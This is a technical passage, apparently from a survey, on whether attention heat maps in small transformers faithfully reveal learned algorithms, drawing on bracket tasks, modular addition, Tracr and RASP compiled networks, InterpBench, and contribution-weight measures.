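Ordinary training can produce stack-like attention. In examples from Ebrahimi and colleagues' network with a start token, nearly all of each symbol's attention went to either the last unclosed opening bracket or the start token. But accuracy on the task doesn't guarantee the expected pattern.

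### Balance and longer strings

On prefixes of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, the trained networks' accuracy was far from perfect. Wen and colleagues infer that the networks had not learned the correct parsing algorithm. If so, the attention patterns may vary partly because the networks learned different flawed procedures. The experiments alone can't establish that a *correct* algorithm does not determine the attention pattern. That conclusion rests on the proof, especially the solution with uniform attention.

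The theory did help explain which networks performed better on long strings. For each network, Wen and colleagues measured the balance violation, which is the size of a closed pair's contribution relative to the total contribution from a short string of unclosed brackets plus one closed pair. Networks with larger violations tended to do worse on long strings.

They then added a term to the training loss that penalises any difference between the network's outputs on a string and its outputs on the same string with several nested pairs placed before it. The added pairs should have no effect because they are closed. This term reduced the balance violation and improved accuracy on long strings.

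When the networks trained on prefixes instead of complete strings, the balance violation no longer predicted their accuracy on long inputs, although the extra training term still helped. Even where it did predict accuracy, a low violation did not show that the attention resembled a stack, because uniform attention is perfectly balanced.

### Interpretable patterns in copying networks

A pattern can also look meaningful but have little to do with the task. Wen and colleagues found such misleading patterns in transformers that copied brackets, where the correct output at each position was the input bracket at that position. In a one-layer network with over 90% accuracy, attention seemed to go only to closing brackets. In a four-layer network, the third layer attended to closing brackets, and the fourth never attended to brackets of one particular kind.

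These patterns are easy to describe, but attending to closing brackets doesn't help a network copy an opening one. The network can copy without attention because the residual stream carries each bracket straight to its own output. Wen and colleagues infer this from the architecture and did not block the attention to confirm that it was irrelevant. In another four-layer network, some patterns fell on the current position, which is the gold position here, but even those might have been unnecessary.

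The bracket-copying networks show that an interpretable attention pattern need not reflect the task. However, copying in place doesn't require attention to move information between positions, so a misleading pattern is easy to produce. The result is therefore little evidence about tasks where information has to move, such as reversal and Pruthi and colleagues' copying task.

### Two algorithms for modular addition

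Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59. They concluded that networks with perfect accuracy could use different algorithms, depending on how much they relied on attention.

Both algorithms first place the numbers on a circle. The Clock algorithm then adds the angles of the two inputs, which requires multiplication because cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Attention can compute these products because it multiplies a value vector that depends on one input by a weight that depends on another.

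The Pizza algorithm averages the two points, which constant attention can do. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and so does the midpoint between 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, so a feed-forward network can work out the sum from the line. The algorithm fails for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because both pairs have their midpoint at the centre although their sums are 8 and 10.

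Networks overcome this by using several circles, with the numbers arranged differently on each. In one network with constant attention, accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three.

The two algorithms also give different scores to a candidate answer c for inputs a and b. With w = 2πk/59, where the whole number k determines the arrangement of the circle, the scores are:

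- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite points. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with constant attention. The Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the network's resulting scores, and the Clock formula accounted for about 75%.

*The Clock and the Pizza* also examines networks whose attention mixed trained and constant weights. Among the networks that arranged numbers in circles, most used the Pizza algorithm when the trained share was low and the Clock algorithm when it was high, with a fairly sharp transition. Wider networks needed a larger trained share to use Clock. All of these networks had 100% validation accuracy, so accuracy did not indicate which algorithm a network used.

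Two papers from 2025 dispute this account. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one more abstract algorithm. It resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Among the numbers from 0 to 90, for example, only 10 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The network does something similar but approximate by combining groups of neurons that each narrow down the possible answers.

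McCracken and colleagues compare this to a search algorithm that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue. Whether the two networks use "the same algorithm" then depends on how much detail the description includes.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the two circuits don't differ even at a lower level. They reanalysed trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza network, two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation in the inputs to a group of neurons, and the points formed the same disc, which is the shape produced by adding pairs of points on a circle. They conclude that the Clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

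This dispute has limited bearing on whether the algorithm determines the attention pattern. If Zhong and colleagues are right, the task alone doesn't reveal which of two algorithms a network uses, or how it uses attention. If their critics are right, networks with constant and with trainable attention can carry out the same algorithm, so the algorithm doesn't determine whether attention has to vary with the input. However, trainable attention could have settled close to uniform weights, which would make the two designs less different than they look. The researchers also set the constant attention themselves, rather than having the network learn it.

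### From the task's algorithm to the model's algorithm

A faithful explanation has to match the model's algorithm, not the one a person would use. Wen and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that uniform attention is unfaithful because it hardly reflects the structure of the bracket task. The uniform network takes an equal share from every position, which lets closed pairs cancel, and its feed-forward network then determines the bracket. Its flat attention pattern is a correct but unhelpful record of the attention step, so in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms it is implausible but not unfaithful.

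The results show that attention patterns fail to identify algorithms. A transformer can solve the bracket task with either a stack-like pattern or a flat one, so knowing the task isn't enough to predict the pattern. Nor is a flat pattern enough to infer the algorithm, because the network could be tracking brackets or adding numbers by the Pizza method. Wen and colleagues prove a related result, that two transformers with different functions can have an identical weight matrix in the same place.

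Whether attention weights are misleading about how a network works depends partly on what people take a weight to mean. In the uniform solution for `([()`, each of the five positions has a weight of 0.2. These weights accurately describe how much weight the head gives each value vector, but not how much each position influences the choice of the next closing bracket. The closed pair at the end has a combined weight of 0.4 but cancels out of the sum, while the square bracket that determines the answer has a weight of only 0.2.

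Researchers have to find out what a particular network does to show that a heat map misrepresents it. Wen and colleagues accept that researchers can find this out. They criticize what they call myopic interpretation, which examines individual components in isolation, and say their results don't contradict efforts to reconstruct a particular model's whole computation.

Attention patterns can be a good starting point for reconstructing the algorithm a model has learned. *From Black Box to Bijection* (2025) describes a small transformer that learned the zeta map, a rule from combinatorics that turns one Dyck path into another. A Dyck path is essentially a bracket string drawn as upward and rightward steps. The researchers recorded which input positions received attention at each output step. Attention skipped the upward steps, tended to start at the highest level of the path, and then often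 moved along consecutive positions. This pattern resembled a known procedure called the sweep map.

*Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) supplements attention heat maps with two other checks on a trained network with 100% accuracy. The researchers removed all attention to upward steps to test whether the network really ignored them, and they verified that its hidden states contained the level of each position, which the proposed algorithm needs. Attention from output to input positions was still the most informative of the internal signals they examined. It gave them a specific, testable hypothesis about the model's algorithm, although another network trained on the same task might attend differently.

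## What attention shows in transformers built from a known program

The researchers who studied the zeta map had to work out what their trained network did before they could interpret its attention. Researchers can also write a program first and then build a transformer that executes it, so the purpose of each attention head follows from a line of code.

### A program for reversal

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed RASP, the language behind most of this work, in *Thinking Like Transformers*. A RASP program works on lists with one entry per position. It starts with two of them, `tokens` (the input) and `indices` (the position numbers, counted from 0), and can do three things:

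- An element-wise step computes a new entry at each position from the entries already there, as a feed-forward network does.
- `select` compares every entry of one list with every entry of another and records a 1 wherever a chosen condition holds. The resulting matrix of 0s and 1s corresponds to an attention pattern.
- `aggregate` takes such a matrix and a list, and for each row averages the list's entries at the selected positions. This corresponds to weighting the value vectors and adding them up.

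With the names slightly changed, the program for reversal is:

```
length   = 1 / aggregate(select_all, first)
opposite = length - indices - 1
flip     = select(indices, opposite, ==)
reverse  = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

Here `select_all` selects every position, and `first` is 1 at the first position and 0 elsewhere. For the input A B C D, line 1 averages 1, 0, 0 and 0 to get 0.25, and the reciprocal is the length, 4. Line 2 gives 3, 2, 1, 0. Line 3 selects, for each reading position, the source position with that number:

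| Reading position | Source 0 (A) | Source 1 (B) | Source 2 (C) | Source 3 (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Line 4 then copies the selected tokens, which gives D C B A. Each `aggregate` needs an attention head, and the second uses the result of the first, so the program needs two layers with one head each.

### From the program to the weights

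A RASP program describes what a transformer should do, and *Tracr* compiles it into the transformer's parameters. Each `select` becomes the matrices that produce queries and keys, and each `aggregate` becomes the matrices that produce value vectors and write the result to the residual stream. Element-wise steps become feed-forward networks, some of which are lookup tables.

For `flip`, the compiler gives every selected pair of positions a score of 1 and every other pair a score of 0. It also puts a start token with a score of ½ before the input, then multiplies all the scores by 100. After the softmax, the selected position's weight is only about 2 × 10⁻²² below 1. If a row selects k positions, each gets a weight of almost exactly 1/k. If it selects none, the start token gets nearly all the weight, because a softmax cannot return a row of zeros.

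Tracr uses the start token for counting too. To find the length of A B C D, a head spreads its attention evenly over the start token and the four letters, so each has a weight of 0.2. The start token has a value of 1 and the letters have a value of 0, so the weighted sum is 0.2. A feed-forward network then computes 1/0.2 − 1 = 4.

The attention weights in a compiled transformer accurately record the `select` steps. In the reversal network, for example, the second head's weights show which position each output comes from.

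### What the pattern leaves out

Different programs can produce the same attention pattern. If the last line of the reversal program were `aggregate(flip, indices)`, both heads would keep the same patterns, but the output would be 3 2 1 0. If a final element-wise step swapped A and B, the patterns would also stay the same, but the output would be D C A B. A heat map shows where a head attends, but not what it copies or what later layers do with the copy. One head can also copy several things at once, because Weiss and colleagues merge `aggregate` steps that share a selector and a layer.

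Another of Tracr's examples computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input x a c x, the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. A feed-forward network marks each "x" with a 1, and a head then averages these marks with equal weights on all positions so far. A program that counted "a" instead would have the same attention pattern. The compiled network also has an earlier attention layer that adds nothing to the residual stream. Its softmax still produces weights that add up to 1, so a heat map of that layer would show a pattern with no function.

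The compiler also affects how much the weights reveal. RASP assumes hard attention, which gives equal weight to the selected positions and none to the others. In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) object that a softmax can only approximate this. They also object that Tracr needs a maximum input length and approximates some feed-forward steps. Their variant, C-RASP, whose programs gather information only by counting, compiles exactly into ordinary softmax attention and works at any input length.

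A C-RASP program for one type of bracket keeps a running count of opening and closing brackets, and the compiled transformer does all this counting with uniform attention. A transformer compiled from any other C-RASP program, such as one for strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's, would also count with uniform attention. The heat maps are accurate, but they don't indicate what the program computes.

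### The objection that compiled transformers are too tidy

The main objection to evidence from compiled transformers is that they are much simpler than trained ones. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) note in *INTERPBENCH* that most of a Tracr network's weights and activations are zero, and that each variable has its own entries in the residual stream. Trained networks tend to pack many variables into the same entries. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) adds that Tracr's transformers use only hard attention.

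The Tracr paper acknowledges that compiled models will always be simpler than real ones and that results may not carry over, and it recommends treating tests on them as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation". It warns that an interpretability method could succeed by exploiting the tidiness of compiled models, and that a sound method might fail because it depends on features that only trained networks have.

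Tracr builds the attention pattern directly from the program's `select` step, so a high score for attention would result from how the compiler works. It would not show whether training produces weights that are as easy to read.

Tracr's developers tried to make their networks more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the residual stream into fewer entries while all other parameters stay fixed. The network that counts "x" went from 14 entries to 6 without getting worse. A sorting network also stayed nearly perfectly accurate, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.8. It apparently stored each token's target position as a single number instead of using a separate entry for each possible position. After training only this one matrix, the source code no longer reliably described the network.

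### InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers to follow a known circuit, meaning a specified set of components and the connections between them. Their collection, InterpBench, contains 86 networks. In 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program. The last uses a simplified version of a circuit that other researchers found in GPT-2, which identifies the indirect object of a sentence.

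The training uses activation patching. When the program assigns a step to one head, the researchers patch that head's output in both the compiled transformer and the new one, and penalise the new one if their answers differ. They also patch heads and feed-forward layers that have no role in the program, and penalise any change in the output. Without this second penalty, components outside the circuit took over part of the computation. Networks trained with both penalties passed both kinds of test on every validation example.

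The resulting networks look more like ordinary ones than Tracr's do. Their parameters are distributed similarly to those of a normally trained transformer, and a circuit-finding method affected the two kinds of network in similar ways. But the circuits may not be completely right. When Gupta and colleagues set components to zero instead of patching them, some components outside the circuit affected the output. They note that many researchers consider this kind of test unreliable.

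They used 16 of the networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, did significantly better than every other method except edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. ACDC would score higher than subnetwork probing, one of the weaker methods, in about 74% of random pairings. An earlier comparison, based on circuits people had worked out by hand, had not shown which of those two was better. The plain version of edge attribution patching, which uses ordinary gradients, did badly.

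The ranking may partly reflect how the networks were made. Their gradients were very small, possibly because of the strict training. Small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage, as in Hao's hand-built bracket network. InterpBench shows that known circuits can separate good methods from bad ones, but a poor score doesn't prove that a method would fail on ordinary networks.

### Scoring attention against a known program

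Gupta and colleagues did not test raw attention weights, and as of December 2026 nobody appears to have scored them against the known circuits in Tracr or InterpBench. The result on Tracr would be known in advance. A test on InterpBench would be informative, but the benchmark specifies which heads and feed-forward layers matter, not which positions a head should attend to. Training constrains what a head's output does but not its attention weights. A researcher would have to take the expected attention pattern from the original RASP program, even though the new network might do the same job with a different pattern.

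The closest thing to such a score is a 2021 comparison by eye. Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for eight tasks, trained transformers of exactly the size each program needs, and judged whether the attention patterns looked like the program's. The histogram task is to count how often each token occurs, and the double histogram task is to count how many different tokens share that count. In the bracket tasks, the network classifies the string up to each position as balanced, still able to become balanced, or already invalid.

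| Task | Layers | Heads per layer | Best accuracy | Attention like the program's? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 2 | 1 | 99.99% | Partly |
| Histogram, with start token | 1 | 1 | 100% | Yes |
| Histogram, no start token | 1 | 2 | 99.97% | No |
| Double histogram | 2 | 2 | 99.58% | No |
| Sorting | 2 | 1 | 99.96% | No |
| Ordering tokens by frequency | 3 | 2 | 95.99% | No |
| Brackets, one type | 2 | 1 | 99.67% | No |
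| Brackets, two types | 3 | 1 | 99.85% | No |

In the reversal network, the second head's pattern looked just like `flip`. The first head should have spread its attention evenly to measure the length, but it attended more to the last position. That would also work, since the number of the last position gives the length.

The six mismatches show that a correct program of the right size is a poor predictor of what a trained network will attend to. Attention may still have accurately represented what those networks computed, because many algorithms can solve the same task and nobody established which ones these networks used.

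Weiss and colleagues then trained networks on three of the tasks (the double histogram, sorting and ordering by frequency) with an extra penalty for any difference between the networks' attention and the program's. Accuracy was above 99% on all three, and the attention patterns now resembled the program's. The networks could therefore learn attention like the program's on these tasks, but they hadn't done so without the penalty.

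Ito, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization*, propose replacing the comparison by eye with a number. An arithmetic expression corresponds to a circuit whose edges run from each input to the operation that uses it. In 2 × x + y, the edges run from 2 and x to the multiplication sign, and from the multiplication sign and y to the plus sign. The circuit can be written as a matrix with a 1 for each edge and a 0 elsewhere. The distance between this matrix and the attention pattern for the same five symbols would measure how closely the network follows the circuit. Ito and colleagues did not test the measure, but they suggest that developers could also use it as a penalty in training.

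The distance would be above zero even for a network that followed the circuit perfectly. The row for the plus sign contains two 1s, but a head's weights in that row must add up to 1, so the closest it can get is 0.5 on each. The rows for 2, x and y contain no edges, but a head's weights in those rows must also add up to 1. Dividing each row by its total would fix the first problem, and a start token could fix the second.

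Ito and colleagues raise the more basic difficulty that different circuits can compute the same polynomial. For example, x × y + x × z equals x × (y + z), and a network that receives the first expression may compute the second. A large distance would then mean only that the network didn't use the circuit as written. A small distance would be better evidence, unless training had rewarded it. Pruthi and colleagues showed with their attention penalty that a network can satisfy a constraint on its attention weights while the information takes another route.

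### Recovering programs from trained transformers

Comparing a trained network with a program someone else wrote doesn't establish what the network does. Since 2023, researchers have also tried to recover the program from a network's parameters. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to read the parameters of Tracr networks and write the RASP code. It reproduced more than 30% of the programs exactly, and more than 70% of its programs did the same thing as the original. But these networks were compiled, and compiled networks are tidier than trained ones.

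*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* applies the idea to normally trained transformers. The method first rewrites the network as a program in a dialect of RASP that keeps the softmax. The rewriting is exact if linear operations can replace the network's rescaling steps, but every path through the network becomes a separate variable. For a network with four layers and four heads per layer that finds the most frequent character in a string, the program had 16,201,616 lines. The researchers then reduced this program to three lines by removing whatever had little causal effect on the output and replacing the remaining matrices with simple named operations where they could.

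They counted a recovery as successful if the short program gave the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. Success depended heavily on whether a network trained on inputs of up to about 50 tokens also worked on inputs of up to 150:

| Type of task | Worked on longer inputs | Of these, recovered | Failed on longer inputs | Of these, recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
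| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The researchers take the failures on networks that don't generalise as a sign that those networks contain no short program. This is plausible, but the five failures on networks that did generalise show that the method can also fail for other reasons. For instance, the rescaling steps could not be made linear for brackets nested up to three deep.

Several recovered programs make the attention weights easy to interpret, though the obvious interpretation is not always the right one. One network continues a list of numbers such as 10 15 4 9 with the same numbers in ascending order. After writing 9, it attends most to 10, the smallest number above 9, and a feed-forward network selects the number with the most weight. After it writes 15, the list has no larger number, so its attention spreads out, and the feed-forward network responds to this diffuse pattern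 by ending the list. Someone who saw only the heat map might well think the head was doing nothing at that step.

A network trained to copy strings without repeated tokens uses two attention steps. The first stores at each position the token just before it. The second attends to the position whose stored token matches the one the network has just written, and copies the token there. After writing A from A B C D, for example, the network attends to B's position, where A is stored, and copies B. For copying backwards, the researchers found a program that also matches tokens, whereas Weiss and colleagues' program calculates positions. If such a network has just written D and needs C next, the second step can attend to D's position and still produce C, provided the first step stored C there. C's own position, the gold position, would then get no weight in that layer, although the heat maps of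 both layers together would explain the output.

The shortest bracket program came from a network trained on one type of bracket, nested up to four deep. The program uses uniform attention to compute what shares of the tokens so far are opening brackets, closing brackets and start tokens. Another opening bracket is legal only if the share of opening brackets minus the share of closing brackets is less than four times the share of start tokens. After `(((`, the test is 0.75 < 4 × 0.25, which is true. After `((((`, it is 0.8 < 4 × 0.2, which is false, so the next bracket must be a closing one. The programs for maximum depths of 2 and 12 were similar but gave opening and closing brackets different weights.

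The pruning step removes variation in the attention scores that hardly affects the output, so a heat map of the network might show uneven attention even though attention in this program is uniform. This is an advantage over looking at raw weights, because the program keeps only the part of the attention pattern that the output depends on.

### Writing the weights directly

In 2026, AI agents began to write transformer weights without a compiler or training (Mehta, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*). An agent sets the weights in code, checks the network's accuracy, and revises the network, under instructions to keep every step understandable. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, all 26 runs on 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting and multiplication, reached 100% accuracy on new examples. The smallest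 networks with perfect accuracy had a median of 166 parameters.

Mehta and colleagues checked that people could understand the networks by having the model describe each one in at most 200 words and having a fresh session rebuild it from the description. The rebuilt networks also performed perfectly on the algorithmic tasks.

Attention is sometimes the least informative part of these networks. The network for finding the greatest common divisor repeatedly replaces two numbers with their difference and the smaller of the two. For example, 12 and 8 become 4 and 8, then 4 and 4, then 0 and 4. Three feed-forward units, repeated 1,000 times, carry out these steps, so no attention pattern would reveal them.

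The method also gives a rare case of natural text where the role of attention is known. The best network for classifying sentiment uses attention heads to pass nearby words to neurons that detect 1,515 hand-written word patterns. A second attention layer finds any earlier negating word and reverses the positive evidence that follows it. In "not a good film", weight on "not" would therefore have a definite meaning, which researchers could not assume for the film-review networks of 2019. But the rules are crude, and although Mehta and colleagues got respectable results on three of four language tasks, their network for the fourth, recognising paraphrases, did worse than always giving the most common answer.

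Larger networks are harder still. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks that involve reading, repairing, compressing or writing weights. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.535 out of 1 overall, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.568 on the 38 tasks it attempted. The tested models could read small networks and write working control programs, but they could not yet repair a language model by editing its weights, or tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

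## Whether an attention weight measures what a position contributes

An idle attention layer in one of Tracr's compiled networks has attention weights but contributes nothing. A weight only multiplies a value vector, so the weight alone doesn't determine the size of the contribution.

An attention weight can be a poor guide to what a position contributes because other weights might have given the same output, the position's value vector may be close to zero, or the position may hold information about tokens elsewhere in the sequence. Small transformers trained on synthetic tasks avoid some but not all of these problems.

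### Different weights with the same output

Suppose an attention head attends to three positions whose value vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2, and weights of 0.5, 0 and 0.5 give 0.5 + 0 + 1.5 = 2. The rest of the network receives the same value from the head in both cases, although the middle position has most of the weight in the first and none in the second.

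*On Identifiability in Transformers* (Brunner, Liu and colleagues, 2019) shows when different attention patterns give the same output. Let T be a matrix with one row per source position, containing the vector that position would add to the head's output if its attention weight were 1. The output is then AT, where A is the attention pattern. A different pattern A + Ã gives the same output whenever ÃT = 0.

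If value vectors have d_v entries, at most d_v of them can be independent. In a sequence longer than d_v, some rows of T are therefore combinations of other rows, so nonzero solutions for Ã exist. The new weights must also add up to 1, which removes one degree of freedom. With n source positions, each row of weights can vary in at least n − d_v − 1 independent directions without changing the output. In the example this is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so for a text of 128 tokens each row can vary in at least 63 directions.

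The new weights can't be negative either. Softmax weights are always above zero, so there is some room to change them, but there may be very little if one position has nearly all the weight.

In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021), Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues object that this proof ignores how a head produces its weights. The scores are dot products of queries and keys, and short keys limit which combinations of scores are possible, so the head may be unable to produce some of the alternative weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar objection to Jain and Wallace's detached weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues had suggested, though still not unique in general. They recommend shorter keys or longer value vectors, and found that transformers with these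 changes classified text as well as ordinary ones.

The general result doesn't apply to many synthetic tasks because their sequences are too short. With 64-entry value vectors, it doesn't guarantee that a 32-token sequence has alternative weights that give the same output. But such alternatives can still exist when tokens repeat. In the earlier reversal example, the value vector depends only on the token. If the input is A B A C, positions 1 and 3 have the same value vector, so the weights (0.02, 0.02, 0.94, 0.02) and (0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02) give the same output. Concentrated attention doesn't prevent this, because moving all of the weight from one A to the other leaves the output unchanged.

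Repeated tokens are fairly common even with a large vocabulary. A random sequence of 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 1,000 contains a repeat about 39% of the time. Repeats are much more common in bracket strings, since two bracket types give only four symbols. If the value vectors depend only on the symbol, a string of 16 brackets has at most four different value vectors, and the weights can vary in at least 12 directions without changing the attention output. A one-layer model avoids this problem only if the value vectors are independent, for instance because all the tokens differ or because the vectors also encode position.

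As in the 2019 dispute, the heat map isn't wrong just because other weights exist. In the example with values 1, 2 and 3, the positions contribute 0.2, 1.2 and 0.6 with one set of weights and 0.5, 0 and 1.5 with the other. A researcher can look up which set the network used.

Brunner and colleagues propose effective attention, which subtracts the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. Both sets of weights in the example give effective weights of about (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These sum to 0.86, and in other cases some can be negative. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers an alternative whose weights do form a probability distribution.

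In BERT, effective attention removed a peak of attention to separator tokens, which mark the end of a passage. But effective attention can also mislead. When the attention weights are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, the middle position contributes nothing, yet its effective attention is 0.29.

### Large weights on small vectors

A more direct correction is to include the value vector in the measurement. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at reading position i as

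y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V)W_O

One way to measure what source position j contributes is to take the length of its weighted vector, ‖α_ij f(x_j)‖, instead of the attention weight α_ij alone. Here f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V) W_O, where x_j is the vector at position j, W_V and b_V produce the value vector, and W_O is the head's output matrix.

In BERT, this measure gave considerably different results from the weights. Separator tokens had large weights but contributed little, because heads that gave them more weight tended to have shorter vectors for them (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. Kobayashi and colleagues also tried the measure on a translation model, where it matched source words to their translations more accurately than the weights did.

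The Bigram-Backcopy task, from *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, shows the same problem in a setting where the rule is known. Each sequence starts with a special token, followed by characters. Usually the next character is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current one. But after a trigger character ("t", "e" or a space), the next character is a copy of the one before the trigger, so "nt" is followed by "n". The network needs to look back only when the current character is a trigger.

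A one-layer, one-head transformer learned the task almost perfectly. At triggers, its attention went to the preceding character, as the rule requires. Everywhere else, it went mostly to the start token, which had the shortest value vector. When the researchers set the head's output to zero, copying became worse than random guessing, but the other predictions were unaffected, because the feed-forward network made them from the current character. An attention heat map would highlight the start token for those predictions, even though they didn't depend on the head.

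This happens because softmax weights must add up to 1, so a head must put its weight somewhere even when it has nothing to contribute. The start token's value vector is short, so weight placed there adds little to the output. As that weight grows, training shortens the vector further, which in turn draws more weight to the start token. When the researchers replaced softmax with ReLU, which can return zero for every position, the network learned the task just as well and the start token no longer drew attention.

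A start token that serves as a resting place for attention may still contribute to the output, though. In the paper's mathematical analysis of a simplified network, there are solutions in which the start token cancels the contribution of the other positions. Suppose the start token has a weight of 0.98 and the other positions share 0.02, with an average vector u. The other positions then contribute 0.02u, and a start vector of −u/49 cancels this exactly, since 0.98 × (−u/49) = −0.02u. Without this tiny vector, the head would add noise to the prediction.

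Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, found something similar in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The first token's vectors pointed slightly away from those of the other tokens, and shrinking them towards zero made the model's predictions worse. A measure based only on length misses such cancellation, so Cunningham and Muça Cirone also take direction into account. If o_i is the output at reading position i, the contribution weight of source position j is

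c_ij = ⟨o_i, α_ij f(x_j)⟩ / ‖o_i‖²

The angle brackets stand for the dot product. Contribution weights add up to 1, and a negative weight means that the position works against the final output.

Brackets show the difference between the measures. Suppose a head tests whether a string such as `(()` still has an open bracket. The start token has a value of 0, an opening bracket 1 and a closing bracket −2, and their weights are in the ratio 5 : 2 : 1. The numbers are invented, but the method works for any string with one bracket type, since each closing bracket cancels one opening bracket. At the last position of `(()`, the head computes the following:

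| Source | Attention weight | Value | Weighted value | Length | Contribution weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First ( | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Second ( | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| ) | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 | 0.2 | −1 |

The output of 0.2 is positive, so a bracket is still open. The largest attention weight is on the start token, which contributes nothing. Measured by length, the three brackets are equal. Only the contribution weights show that the closing bracket has the opposite effect from the opening ones. None of the measures identifies the first bracket as the unclosed one, nor should they, because this head counts brackets without matching them.

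To compare the measures on real models, Cunningham and Muça Cirone removed the value vectors of the tokens that each measure ranked highest or lowest. If a measure is good, removing its highest-ranked tokens should do the most damage and removing its lowest-ranked tokens the least. Across four language models, raw attention weights gave the worst rankings, adding length improved them, and contribution weights gave the best. They left resting tokens out of the main comparison because removing them does damage out of proportion to their meaning. The test also favors their measure somewhat, because it deletes the vectors used to compute it.

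Restricting the model to one layer doesn't solve this problem, since it arises in both the character task and the bracket example, which need only one. The problem disappears when the value vectors are equally long and don't cancel, as in the reversal example, where a position with a weight of 0.94 contributes 94% of what the head adds up. By contrast, when Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention to certain words, the value vectors of those words grew to make up for their small weights.

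### Where a head looks and what it copies

For a one-layer transformer without feed-forward networks, Elhage and colleagues use two tables to separate where a head attends from what it copies. Both tables have a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The first is computed from the query and key matrices and lists the attention score that each reading token gives each source token. The second is computed from the value and output matrices and lists how attending to each source token changes the score of each possible next token.

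Softmax makes each attention weight depend on all the source tokens, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. A token's score can stay the same while its weight changes from almost 1 to almost 0. Reading these tables as a list of separate rules, such as "an earlier A and a current B make C more likely", can therefore mislead.

Consider a task with only four strings: ACQT, ADQF, BCQF and BDQT. The network reads the first three letters and predicts the last. No single letter helps, because T and F are equally common after each of A, B, C, D and Q. A sum of separate rules for each letter therefore can't solve the task, but two attention heads in one layer can.

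At Q, the first head gives B a score of 20, C and D a score of 0, and A and Q a score of −20. Its output is T when its attention goes to C, F when it goes to D, and nothing when it goes to B. The second head has the scores of A and B swapped. It writes F for C, T for D and nothing for A. Each head then gives practically all its weight to one letter:

| Input | First head attends to | It writes | Second head attends to | It writes | Prediction |
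|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A C Q | C | T | A | nothing | T |
| A D Q | D | F | A | nothing | F |
| B C Q | B | nothing | C | F | F |
| B D Q | B | nothing | D | T | T |

In the first head, C has a score of 0 in both A C Q and B C Q. Its weight is almost 1 in the first string and almost 0 in the second, because A's score is far below 0 and B's is far above 0.

This example is a problem for the corrections as well as for raw weights. In B C Q, both the length measure and contribution weights attribute the whole output to C. Yet replacing B with A would change the correct answer from F to T. B affects the prediction by drawing the first head's attention away from C and leaving the second head free to attend to C, but it contributes no vector of its own. A measure built from weighted vectors takes the weights as given, so it misses a token that only changes the weights.

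Competition between positions also makes it hard for a transformer to learn a rule that is a simple sum. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) describes a synthetic dataset with ten words, each of which adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a class (the logarithm of the odds in its favour). A word worth 1.5 should add 1.5 each time it occurs. SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input words, recovered the right amounts from an ordinary feed-forward network trained on this data, but not from transformers.

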